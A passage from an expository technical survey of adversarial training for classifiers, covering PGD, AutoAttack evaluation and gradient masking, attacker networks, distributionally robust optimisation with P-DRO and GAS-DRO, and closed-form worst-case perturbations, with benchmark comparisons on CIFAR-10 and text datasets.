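# Generating worst-case training data without an adversary network

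## The worst-case training problem and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models robust by training them on data altered so that the model does badly on it. The method grew out of the discovery that a neural network can label photographs very accurately and still fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, lists an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% once an attacker may adjust each image slightly.

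Training on the worst altered versions of an input requires finding them first. Some researchers train a second neural network to produce inputs that the first performs badly on. Others search for these inputs, calculate them or sample them instead. Both approaches address the same mathematical problem.

### The minimax objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's prediction for an input x gets further from the correct label y. A low average says very little about what happens just next to any particular x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with this by putting a maximum inside the average:

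$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, is a search with the weights fixed for the change δ, from a set S of permitted changes, that raises the loss most. The input altered by this change is the worst-case example. Outside the brackets, training adjusts the weights to reduce the worst-case loss. Minimising against a worst case is much older than deep learning (Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald), but it suited 2017, when most defences targeted particular known attacks. If the worst-case loss is small, no permitted change can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

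However, this guarantee applies only to the true maximum loss. A search that falls short of the maximum returns a loss that is too low, so training on its results reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound can fall while the worst-case loss stays the same. Training on an overestimate of the worst-case loss avoids this problem but has others, and many of the methods differ in whether they underestimate or overestimate it.

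### What the attacker may change

The set S is the threat set. For images it is nearly always a norm ball, meaning all changes up to a certain size ε. Under the most common norm, ℓ∞, the size of a change is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the standard limit for CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, lets every value move by up to eight levels in either direction. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is ordinary Euclidean length, and the usual limit is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the ℓ∞ ball around it is a 3,072-dimensional cube with 2^3072 corners, which is too many to check.

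A threat set can also contain whole distributions of data. One then minimises over θ the highest average loss that any distribution Q in the set can produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

This is distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. In a norm ball, each image can change by up to 8/255, regardless of how much the others change. A DRO set can instead limit how far the data move on average, so the worst distribution may move a few vulnerable points a long way and leave the rest alone. Other sets keep every point in place and allow only the weights to change, for instance by giving more weight to a rare group.

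A model that is robust in one of these senses may not be robust in another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats perturbations and distribution shifts as separate problems with separate algorithms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a guarantee may depend on a threat model that natural changes in the data do not imply. Readers can therefore learn very little from a robustness figure without knowing its threat set.

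### Standard adversarial training

The usual way to approximate the inner maximisation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite the name climbs the loss here. It relies on the same calculus as ordinary training. Backpropagation can give the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels as easily as with respect to the weights, and PGD uses the pixel slopes:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_S\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t-1},\, y))\big)$$

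For one image and an ℓ∞ ball, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting change δ inside the ball.
2. Run the altered image forward through the network to get the loss, and backward to get the slope for every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the ball: cut off any part of the change that exceeds ε.
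5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 k times, then update the weights on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training example.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the typical settings of ten steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. If a pixel is already 7/255 above its original value and the slope still points up, the next step takes it to 9/255 above that value and the projection cuts it back to 8/255. With k = 1 and no random start, the procedure becomes the fast gradient sign method, the simplest one-step attack.

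Each of the k attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update needs one more of each, so by a simple count, training with k = 10 takes eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues put the figure at nine times, presumably because an attack step can skip computing gradients for the weights. Much of the interest in alternatives comes from the need to reduce this computation.

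In principle, PGD can stop far below the true maximum, because a neural network's loss can have many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested whether this happens by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart, but their loss values were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, but conceded that isolated ones might exist.

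The conjecture has held up rather well. The strongest attacks in the original paper left its CIFAR-10 network with 46% accuracy, and the leaderboard still lists the method at 44.04% under a much stronger test from 2020. Very few defences from those years lost so little accuracy under stronger tests. Researchers therefore call training on multi-step PGD examples standard adversarial training, and any other way of finding worst-case data has to be compared with it.

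### Other ways to find the worst case

PGD starts from scratch on every image. An attacker network, an approach related to generative adversarial networks (GANs), is meant to reuse what it learned from earlier images. It is a second model that learns to map an input to a harmful change in one pass. Training updates its weights to raise the first model's loss and the first model's weights to lower it.

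Without an adversary network, one can optimise each input separately, as PGD does, perhaps with a penalty on distance instead of a hard limit. One can also approximate the model near the input with a simpler function whose maximum has a formula, or compute a provable upper bound on the loss. Another option is to score a pool of candidates, such as rotated copies of an image or the outputs of an image generator, and keep the hardest.

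Several of these methods still use a second network, which counts as an attacker only if its weights are trained to raise the classifier's loss. A network that learns to copy changes an optimiser has already found, or to sample from a distribution fixed by some other criterion, is only a faster way to get results determined by other means. An image generator trained only to imitate photographs does not become an attacker when someone later steers it towards difficult images, because its weights do not change. This rule is somewhat arbitrary in borderline cases, but it reflects a practical difference, because two networks training against each other can develop at mismatched rates and a fixed network avoids that problem.

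### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

The natural measure of success is robust accuracy, the fraction of test images for which no change within the limit produces a wrong answer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this definition. Nobody can check every allowed change, so in practice researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The paper points out that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. A weak attack therefore makes every defence look more robust than it is, and the overstatement is much larger for some defences than for others.

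Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, worked out two ways in which PGD itself becomes a weak attack. One is the fixed step size, on which the outcome depends heavily. The other lies in the cross-entropy loss that most people use. Write z for the network's raw class scores and p for the probabilities it derives from them. The slope of the loss with respect to the input is then

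$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p for that class is nearly 1 and the others are nearly 0, so every term in the gradient is also nearly 0. Computer arithmetic rounds these terms to exactly zero, PGD has no gradient to follow, and the evaluator records the image as robust. Anyone can produce this state by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions. Croce and Hein did the reverse on one published defence, dividing its scores by a constant. Nearly all the gradient entries had been zero with the original scores, and PGD had been ineffective. After the division, the same attack gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

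Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two of them are versions of PGD that begin with a large step and halve it, going back to the best point so far, whenever progress stalls. One version keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other replaces it with a ratio of score differences,

$$\frac{w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where w is the highest score of any wrong class and the denominator is the gap between the highest and the third-highest score overall. (AutoAttack itself uses a variant aimed at one wrong class at a time.) Multiplying all scores by a constant cancels out of the ratio, so inflated confidence no longer hides anything. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses none: it makes up to 5,000 guesses and looks only at the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran the battery on more than 50 classifiers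 from 35 papers. It lowered the reported robust accuracy in all but two cases, and for 13 models by more than 10%.

AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness, for example in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). A PGD score alone is especially suspect when the model was trained on PGD examples, because, as *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) notes, the model is being tested with the same attack it was trained on. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores varies. For large models from multi-step training, Bartoldson and colleagues put it at about one percentage point, using 40-step PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a one-step method scored 51.31% against 50-step PGD but 42.43% against AutoAttack.

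AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, an add-on for trained networks that flattens small variations in their internal features, raised the AutoAttack score of the leaderboard's top model to 75.28%. The flattening also blocks the gradients that three of AutoAttack's four attacks depend on. When evaluators replaced it with a smooth substitute during the backward pass, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same model without the add-on. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on the uncorrected 75.28%. The score of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence lower on the leaderboard, falls from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% under a modified attack.

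When an attack without access to a model's gradients does better than one with access, the gradients may be hidden, since extra information should not make an attacker weaker. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, includes a check of this kind in its screening and tolerates a discrepancy of up to 0.15 between the two kinds of attack. Hidden gradients are also why RobustBench's maintainers ask outsiders for attacks designed against specific defences.

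Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model provably classifies correctly under every change in the threat set. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For one certified model on the leaderboard, the two bounds are less than half a point apart, with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Training for a provable bound has so far greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

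### Where standard adversarial training stands

The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues. Their recipe is recognisably the one from 2017, with ten PGD steps per image, though they use a variant of the loss called TRADES that balances accuracy on clean and on altered images. What changed is mostly scale. The network is a WideResNet, a convolutional design whose two numbers give depth and width, and it trained on 300 million synthetic images from generative models on top of CIFAR-10's own. (Those generators are not attackers: they learned to imitate the data, with no regard to the classifier's loss.)

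Wu, Song and colleagues reached a somewhat higher figure, 74.97% (74.94% in their detailed results), which does not appear on the leaderboard. Their paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it with 50 million synthetic images for 10,000 epochs, a very long run.

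| Model | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | about 46 million | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million (estimated from shallower versions) | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
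| Wu and colleagues, ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Extra data accounts for a large part of the rise in robust accuracy. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) shows that the best AutoAttack results without additional data rose only from 44.04% to 61.10%. Wu and colleagues varied the mix of original and synthetic images used to train their smaller transformer. Against 40-step PGD, it scored 56.85% with the original images alone and 73.77% when nine in ten training images were synthetic. This 17-point difference is larger than most differences between rival ways of finding worst-case examples. A new method that reports 55% on a small network with no extra data may well be better than standard adversarial training at finding such examples, but confirming this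 requires a baseline with the same network and data.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The 98 robust models that Bunzel collected for this threat set average 87.49% accuracy on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of undefended networks with the same or a closely related design.

A robust accuracy of 100% may not be the right target. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling experiments that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for their record model. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 also examined the 2,629 altered test images that defeated the record model, and judged that 727 no longer showed their labelled class properly. Some looked like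 a different animal. Excluding those 727 images, the model scores 79.49%. Given who the judges were, the count is rough, but it suggests that the ε = 8/255 ball contains changes that a person would notice and be misled by.

### Three meanings of stability

People often call one training method more stable than another, which can mean at least three things that need separate measurements.

The word can refer to convergence, meaning whether the weights and the worst-case data settle or keep changing in response to each other. Convergence can depend on settings unrelated to the attack. When Wu and colleagues trained a WideResNet with the optimiser settings that suited their transformer, training became unstable, and they fixed this by halving the learning rate and doubling the weight decay.

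In catastrophic overfitting, a model being trained on one-step adversarial examples abruptly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while its clean accuracy stays high. This may not show in the training loss, so one has to test the model with a stronger attack during training.

The remaining meaning is spread, which is how much the final result varies between random seeds and between settings. By this measure alone, a method that has collapsed can rank as more stable than one that still works. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives an example, averaged over three seeds. At ε = 12/255, one method ended with 30.17% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a spread of 1.16 points, while another had collapsed to 0.00% with a spread of 0.00.

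## Training a second network as the attacker

PGD's searches for different images are similar because they use the same classifier and loss. An attacker network is meant to exploit that similarity. Researchers tried several forms of this between 2017 and 2022, mostly on small images. Some of the attackers were faster than PGD, but it was difficult to train the two networks well against each other.

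### One round of training

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small convolutional network as the attacker. In the main design, the attacker receives each image together with the gradient of the classifier's loss.

1. Run the clean images through the classifier, forward and backward, to get the slope of the loss for every pixel value.
2. Feed each image and its slopes into the attacker, which returns a change δ. The attacker's last layer squashes every value into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies it by ε, so the change always lies inside the ℓ∞ ball and needs no projection.
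3. Add the change to the image and compute the classifier's loss on the result.
4. Pass the slope of that loss back through the classifier into the attacker, and move the attacker's weights in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Move the classifier's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the altered images.

With φ for the attacker's weights and g for its output, the two networks are playing the game

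$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\ x+g_{\phi}(x, \nabla_x L),\ y\big)\Big].$$

PGD searches over the 3,072 numbers in each image's change separately, whereas this game searches over one set of weights, φ, that all images share. No choice of φ can produce a higher loss than the best change for each image. The attacker's loss is therefore another lower bound on the worst-case loss, and this bound is loose if the attacker network is too small or badly trained.

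The procedure resembles GAN training, including its instability, but the two networks have different jobs. In a GAN, a generator turns random noise into synthetic images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator's images become more realistic until, ideally, the discriminator can do no better than guessing. Here, the attacker starts from a real image, and its opponent is a classifier that labels what the image shows, such as a cat or a truck. The attacker isn't rewarded for realism, and only the limit ε keeps the altered image close to the original.

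### Why the two networks may never settle

The smallest example of the problem is f(x, y) = xy, where one player lowers f by changing x and the other raises it by changing y. The solution is (0, 0), where neither player can gain by moving alone. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. Under simultaneous gradient descent-ascent (GDA) with a step of 0.1, the players go from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1), and the squared distance from the solution rises from 2 to 2.02. For any step size η and any starting point,

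$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

so a step of 0.1 adds exactly 1% to the squared distance every time, and the distance never shrinks. The path is a widening spiral. Smaller steps only slow the widening: Jiang and colleagues illustrate the same game with a step of 0.0001, for which the growth is one part in a hundred million per step and the path looks like a circle.

Taking turns helps only partly. If y moves after x has changed, the players go from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.09) and then keep moving around the ellipse x² + y² − 0.1xy = 1.9. They no longer drift outwards, but they never reach the equilibrium.

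Real classifiers have far more complicated losses, and many GANs train well without any guarantee of convergence. Still, several groups added a remedy for exactly this problem. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, reasoned that the classifier should lower the loss it will face after the attacker's next step, rather than the loss it faces now. If the attacker takes steps of size σ, the slope of this anticipated loss is the slope of

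$$f(\theta,\phi)+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left\|\frac{\partial f(\theta,\phi)}{\partial \phi}\right\|^2 .$$

The added term is large wherever the attacker could still raise the loss steeply, so training steers the classifier away from those points. In the xy game, a penalty with weight γ adds γ/2 · x², which acts like friction. With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the spiral turns inwards and the squared distance shrinks by about 9% per step on average. If γ is smaller than the step size, the distance still grows.

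On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the benefit of the penalty depended on how much the attacker could change the images. At the largest limit in Hamm and Mehra's experiments, a fifth of the range from black to white, a classifier from plain alternating training misclassified 89.7% of the digits altered by an attacker trained specifically against it. With the penalty, the error rate was 36.4%. The two classifiers performed about equally well at the two smallest limits, and also on CIFAR-10.

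Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, used the same kind of penalty from GAN research but also found that the classifier tended to overpower the attacker. Training could reach a point where the attacker seemed unable to improve, although a few more steps on its weights would have made it stronger. They therefore gave the attacker five gradient steps on each batch, and on MNIST they also ran five such updates for every update of the classifier. These extra steps use up some of the time that an attacker network is supposed to save.

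### Results for image classifiers

The figures from these experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Most of the papers tested their classifiers with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which optimizes the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. Only one paper discussed here reports AutoAttack scores, and it uses the attacker network only for a starting point.

Jiang and colleagues found that the classifier's robustness depended heavily on the attacker's input. When the attacker received only the image, the classifier kept 94.53% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.01% under 20-step PGD. When it also received the slopes, robust accuracy was 51.17%, and a version that applied the attacker twice reached 54.32%. The figure for PGD training was 47.04%, but they copied it from Mądry and colleagues instead of retraining the classifier, so some of the gap may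 come from other training settings. The comparison on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, is better controlled because they did retrain the baseline. Under 100-step PGD, the classifier trained with the two-step attacker had 29.75% accuracy, compared with 22.06% for the baseline.

Training with the attacker network was also faster than PGD training. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 805 seconds with the two-step attacker and 618 with the one-step attacker, compared with 1,311 for PGD training and 107 for ordinary training.

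One of their results is implausibly high. When the attacker was combined with a method that alters labels as well as images, the classifier appeared to reach 80.87% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, without extra data. The leaderboard's record under AutoAttack is 73.71%, set by a model trained on 300 million additional images. PGD most likely missed changes that a better attack would have found. Results for a slimmer version of the attacker also call for caution, because its classifier scored 53.02% under 20-step PGD but only 42.72% under CW.

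Wang and Yu had more success with an attacker that receives only the image, perhaps because of the penalty and the additional attacker steps. On CIFAR-10, their classifier was 44.28% accurate under 10-step PGD and 91.08% accurate on clean images, compared with 41.16% and 75.30% for a PGD-trained classifier. On MNIST, the PGD-trained classifier was more robust, with 92.92% against 87.09%. The CIFAR-10 lead is not very secure, because their classifier's accuracy fell from 72.81% under a one-step attack to 44.28% under ten steps, while the PGD-trained classifier's fell only from 47.63% to 41.16%. Such a steep drop suggests that more steps would have lowered their classifier's accuracy further.

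They were mainly interested in attacks by someone who cannot see the classifier's weights. On images that PGD had altered to fool a separate, ordinarily trained network, their classifier scored 79.48% and the PGD-trained one scored 74.23%. Their classifier led because it was more accurate on clean images. The attack lowered its accuracy by nearly twelve points, compared with only about one point for the PGD-trained classifier.

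An attacker network doesn't need the image as input. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) uses a generator that turns random noise into a change that can be applied to any image. The generator is trained to increase the optimal transport distance between the clean and altered images in a batch, which is the lowest total cost of matching one group with the other. This cost is calculated from the classifier's internal features for the images. The classifier is trained to reduce this distance along with its usual loss.

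How well this method compared with PGD training depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10 the classifier scored 57.50% under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.91% for PGD training. Its lead shrank to about three points under 100-step PGD, and under 100-step CW it scored 27.54%, compared with 46.54% for PGD training. A robust classifier has to withstand all of these attacks, so the method was much less robust than PGD training. Much of its robustness came from the distance term in the classifier's loss. Without that term, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell to 24.55%, even with the generator still in place.

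Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, took a more modest approach and replaced only PGD's rule for choosing the next step. Their attacker is a recurrent network, which carries a memory h from one step to the next, and it handles every pixel value separately:

$$\delta_t=\tanh(V h_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=\tanh(U g_t+W h_t),$$

where g is the slope for that pixel value. The memory holds ten numbers, so V and U have ten weights each and W has a hundred, 120 in total. They left out the constant terms that such networks usually contain. Near a maximum the slope is almost zero and the change should stop growing, but a constant would keep pushing it away.

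This attacker produced small, consistent gains. A WideResNet trained with it had 45.98% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured as the lowest score over five attacks, against 45.13% with PGD training. With the TRADES loss, the scores were 54.11% and 52.68%. However, an epoch on a smaller network took 2.2 times as long as with PGD, because the method still runs ten attack steps and must also train the attacker through all of them. Xiong and Hsieh also reran L2L-DA, an earlier convolutional attacker with 500,944 weights. Training with it was far slower than with their own attacker and gave 44.19% robust accuracy, slightly below PGD training.

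### A network that supplies only the starting point

A hybrid design uses the network only to choose where the attack starts, and gets more benefit from it. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-layer network that takes the image and the signs of the loss gradient at that image, and returns a starting change inside the ball. The fast gradient sign method then takes one step from there. Because this step uses the classifier's current gradient, the attack can still work from a somewhat poor start.

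On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, the hybrid scored 48.50% under AutoAttack after 83 minutes of training. Ten-step PGD training scored 48.68% after 265 minutes. Two-step PGD, which like the hybrid computes two gradients per image but has no second network, scored 44.47% after 77 minutes. The learned start therefore added about four points and six minutes of training. On a WideResNet, the hybrid scored 51.17% and PGD training scored 51.67%, but the hybrid took less than a third of the time.

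The gradient mattered here too. When the attacker network received only the image, the classifier suffered catastrophic overfitting and ended at 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is probably because the classifier keeps changing, and an attacker without its gradient has to rely on what it learned from the classifier's earlier weights. Even so, Jia and colleagues found that robustness improved as they updated the attacker less often, down to one update for every 20 of the classifier, and then declined slightly.

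| Attacker | Test on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | PGD training, same test | Training time relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, two steps | 20-step PGD | 54.32% | 47.04% (copied) | 0.6 |
| Wang and Yu | 10-step PGD | 44.28% | 41.16% | not reported |
| Baytaş and Deb | 100-step CW | 27.54% | 46.54% | not reported |
| Xiong and Hsieh, WideResNet | lowest of five attacks | 45.98% | 45.13% | 2.2 (on a smaller network) |
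| Jia and colleagues, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.50% | 48.68% | 0.3 |

The rows use different classifiers and attacks, so only comparisons within a row are very informative. The evidence is soundest for the hybrid, which is faster at roughly equal robustness.

### Attackers that model a whole distribution

An attacker can also look for a bad distribution of data instead of a bad change to each input. This suits text, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) used a language model as the attacker in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The model assigns a probability q(x, y) to every labelled sentence and is trained to put more probability on sentences that the classifier gets wrong. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions' probabilities,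 keeps q near the distribution p of the real data. They call the method P-DRO, for parametric DRO.

Training this attacker directly on the classifier's loss works badly. The loss is an average over sentences the language model generates, so changing the model's weights changes which sentences come up. The usual way to estimate the gradient is to sample sentences and multiply each one's loss by the gradient of its log-probability, but these products vary so much between samples that the updates are very noisy. Enforcing the KL limit exactly is also intractable for a large language model, and a poor language model would give the classifier nonsense to train on.

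P-DRO gets around these problems in stages. The classifier never trains on generated text. It trains on the real sentences, each weighted by q/q₀, where q₀ is the language model as it was after ordinary training on the data. At the start q equals q₀, all the weights are 1, and the first step is the same as in ordinary training. For the language model, a price τ per unit of KL divergence replaces the strict limit. With the ratio p/q₀ treated as constant, the worst distribution then has a formula: it is proportional to p(x, y) times e raised to the power of the loss divided by τ. The language model trains to match this target, by minimising

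$$-\frac{1}{Z}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[e^{L(\theta,x,y)/\tau}\,\log q(x,y)\Big],$$

where Z makes the weights average to one. This is ordinary language-model training on real sentences, except that badly classified sentences count for more. At the setting τ = 0.01, a sentence whose loss is 0.01 higher counts about 2.7 times as much. Getting to this convenient form requires measuring the KL divergence in the reverse direction, which Michel and colleagues call a rather crude approximation.

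In this form the language model hardly counts as an attacker network, because its updates fit a target that a formula has already fixed instead of directly maximizing the classifier's loss. P-DRO became stable largely by giving up direct maximization. On a toy problem with two groups of points, direct maximization diverged in every run. Adding an approximate KL limit gave 58.41% accuracy on the worse group, with a standard deviation of 9.25 points over ten runs. The relaxed objective gave 64.32%, with a standard deviation of 1.31 points.

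The text experiments also measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest. In BiasedSST, a set of film reviews, Michel and colleagues added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones, which meant a classifier could score well by looking for "so". The other two datasets, DWMW17 and FDCL18, consist of tweets labelled for toxic language, with groups defined by label and variety of English. The natural baseline is analytic KL-DRO, which weights the examples by a closed-form formula and needs no language model.

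| Training method | BiasedSST | DWMW17 | FDCL18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.15% ± 0.97 | 53.19% ± 1.70 | 19.57% ± 7.00 |
| Analytic KL-DRO | 28.11% ± 2.16 | 54.13% ± 1.14 | 17.54% ± 6.41 |
| P-DRO | 34.98% ± 9.39 | 69.06% ± 1.70 | 30.25% ± 10.13 |
| DRO with the groups known in training | 67.71% ± 3.03 | 74.50% ± 1.74 | 55.23% ± 3.97 |

P-DRO had the best mean of the methods that are not given the groups. A plausible reason is that a language model gives similar sentences similar weights, whereas the analytic method weights each sentence separately and can put large weights on mislabelled ones. But P-DRO's results varied a great deal between runs on two of the three datasets, and its accuracy over all reviews on BiasedSST was 84.21%, compared with 92.45% for the analytic method.

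Deciding when to stop training was also difficult. On the BiasedSST validation data, the checkpoint with the best average accuracy had 0.00% accuracy on the worst group. Michel and colleagues instead saved the language models from different stages of training and kept the classifier whose highest loss against any of them was lowest. This classifier reached 32.17% on the worst group, compared with 50.95% if the choice had been made with knowledge of the groups. Saved attackers can therefore help with validation as well as training, though imperfectly.

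P-DRO can only reweight existing examples. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, object that the worst case may lie outside the observed data. The KL divergence of q from p is infinite if q gives any probability to something that p rules out, so limiting the divergence excludes all new kinds of data. Their method, GAS-DRO, uses a generative model as the attacker. In their experiments, this is a diffusion model, which produces data by removing noise step by step. The threat set contains every setting of the model's weights that keeps its denoising error on the real data below ε.

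Wen and Yang prove that this error, plus terms that do not depend on the weights, bounds the KL divergence in the other direction, of p from q. This divergence is large when the model stops covering part of the real data, but not when it still covers that data and also generates something new. The diffusion model can therefore move towards unfamiliar data on which the predictor does badly.

GAS-DRO uses policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, to find the worst setting of the generative model's weights. Generated samples earn a high reward when the predictor has a high loss on them, and an adjustable penalty on the denoising error keeps the model inside the threat set. Because training again adjusts the weights to raise the predictor's loss, the generative model is an attacker network. Wen and Yang prove that under their assumptions training approaches a stationary point, where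 the slope is zero, though this point may not be the best solution. In their experiments on series prediction and image classification, GAS-DRO did better on shifted data than earlier DRO methods that use generative models. P-DRO was tested against an analytic formula instead.

### The case for an attacker network

The usual argument for training an attacker network is speed, since it replaces PGD's many steps with a single pass. Updating the attacker also adds to training time, and measured training times range from a third of PGD's to more than twice PGD's.

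A more interesting argument for an attacker network is that it can reuse what it learns across images, since harmful changes to different images have something in common. Wang and Yu trained an attacker that received only the class label, so it could produce only ten fixed patterns, one per class. Adding these patterns cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.59% to 11.17%. PGD has to find such patterns again for every image. However, the same ten patterns barely affected a PGD-trained classifier, whose accuracy fell from 75.71% to 74.78%. Patterns this general may be the easiest to train away, and the remaining weaknesses are probably more specific to each image.

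An attacker network can also make changes for which there is no convenient gradient. It can shift a distribution of sentences or, as in PAIRED, design whole environments for a reinforcement-learning agent. Even within a norm ball, it may find attacks that a simple search misses. Hamm and Mehra trained MNIST classifiers to resist one-step gradient attacks, and at one perturbation limit the best classifier misclassified at most 14.4% of the digits altered by those attacks. An attacker network trained against that classifier fooled it on every digit. This comparison favors the attacker network, since the classifier had been trained only against one-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks were also very effective against classifiers trained to resist attacker networks.

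Removing the attacker network does not by itself prevent cycling. Hamm and Mehra also trained a classifier without a second network. They computed one-step adversarial examples for the whole dataset, retrained the classifier on these and the clean images, and repeated this for 80 rounds. At the same limit, the classifier from the first retraining misclassified 1.5% of the test digits altered by the attack it had trained against, but 89.2% of those altered by the next round's attack. Retraining against that next attack lowered its error there to 1.7%, but raised its error under the first attack to 84.1%. After 80 rounds, it still misclassified 35.2% of the test digits altered by the first attack. Recomputing the examples at every weight update, as standard adversarial training does, lowered that error to 13.0%.

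## One-step and closed-form perturbations

For a linear model, a formula gives the worst-case example exactly, so neither PGD nor an attacker network is needed. For a neural network, the same formula is only approximate, but it takes one gradient computation, while PGD typically takes ten. Training on these one-step examples is called fast adversarial training. It can nearly match the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training, although in the simplest versions robust accuracy tends to collapse partway through training.

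### The worst change to a linear model

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum w·x + b and answers yes if the sum is positive. If the label y is 1 for yes and −1 for no, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive whenever the answer is right. Changing the input by δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). The change in margin does not depend on x, so the same δ is the worst change for every input with the same label.

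How far the margin can fall depends on the norm that limits δ. The dual norm of w,

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta ,$$

is the most that a change of size one can add to the weighted sum. Since δ and −δ have the same size, a change of size ε can also lower the margin by ε‖w‖\_\*, and by no more than that.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most harmful choice moves every value the full distance ε, in the direction determined by the sign of its weight. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the ℓ1 norm is the dual of ℓ∞. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the length of δ, the vector of all the changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most the length of w times the length of δ, with equality when the two point the same way, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

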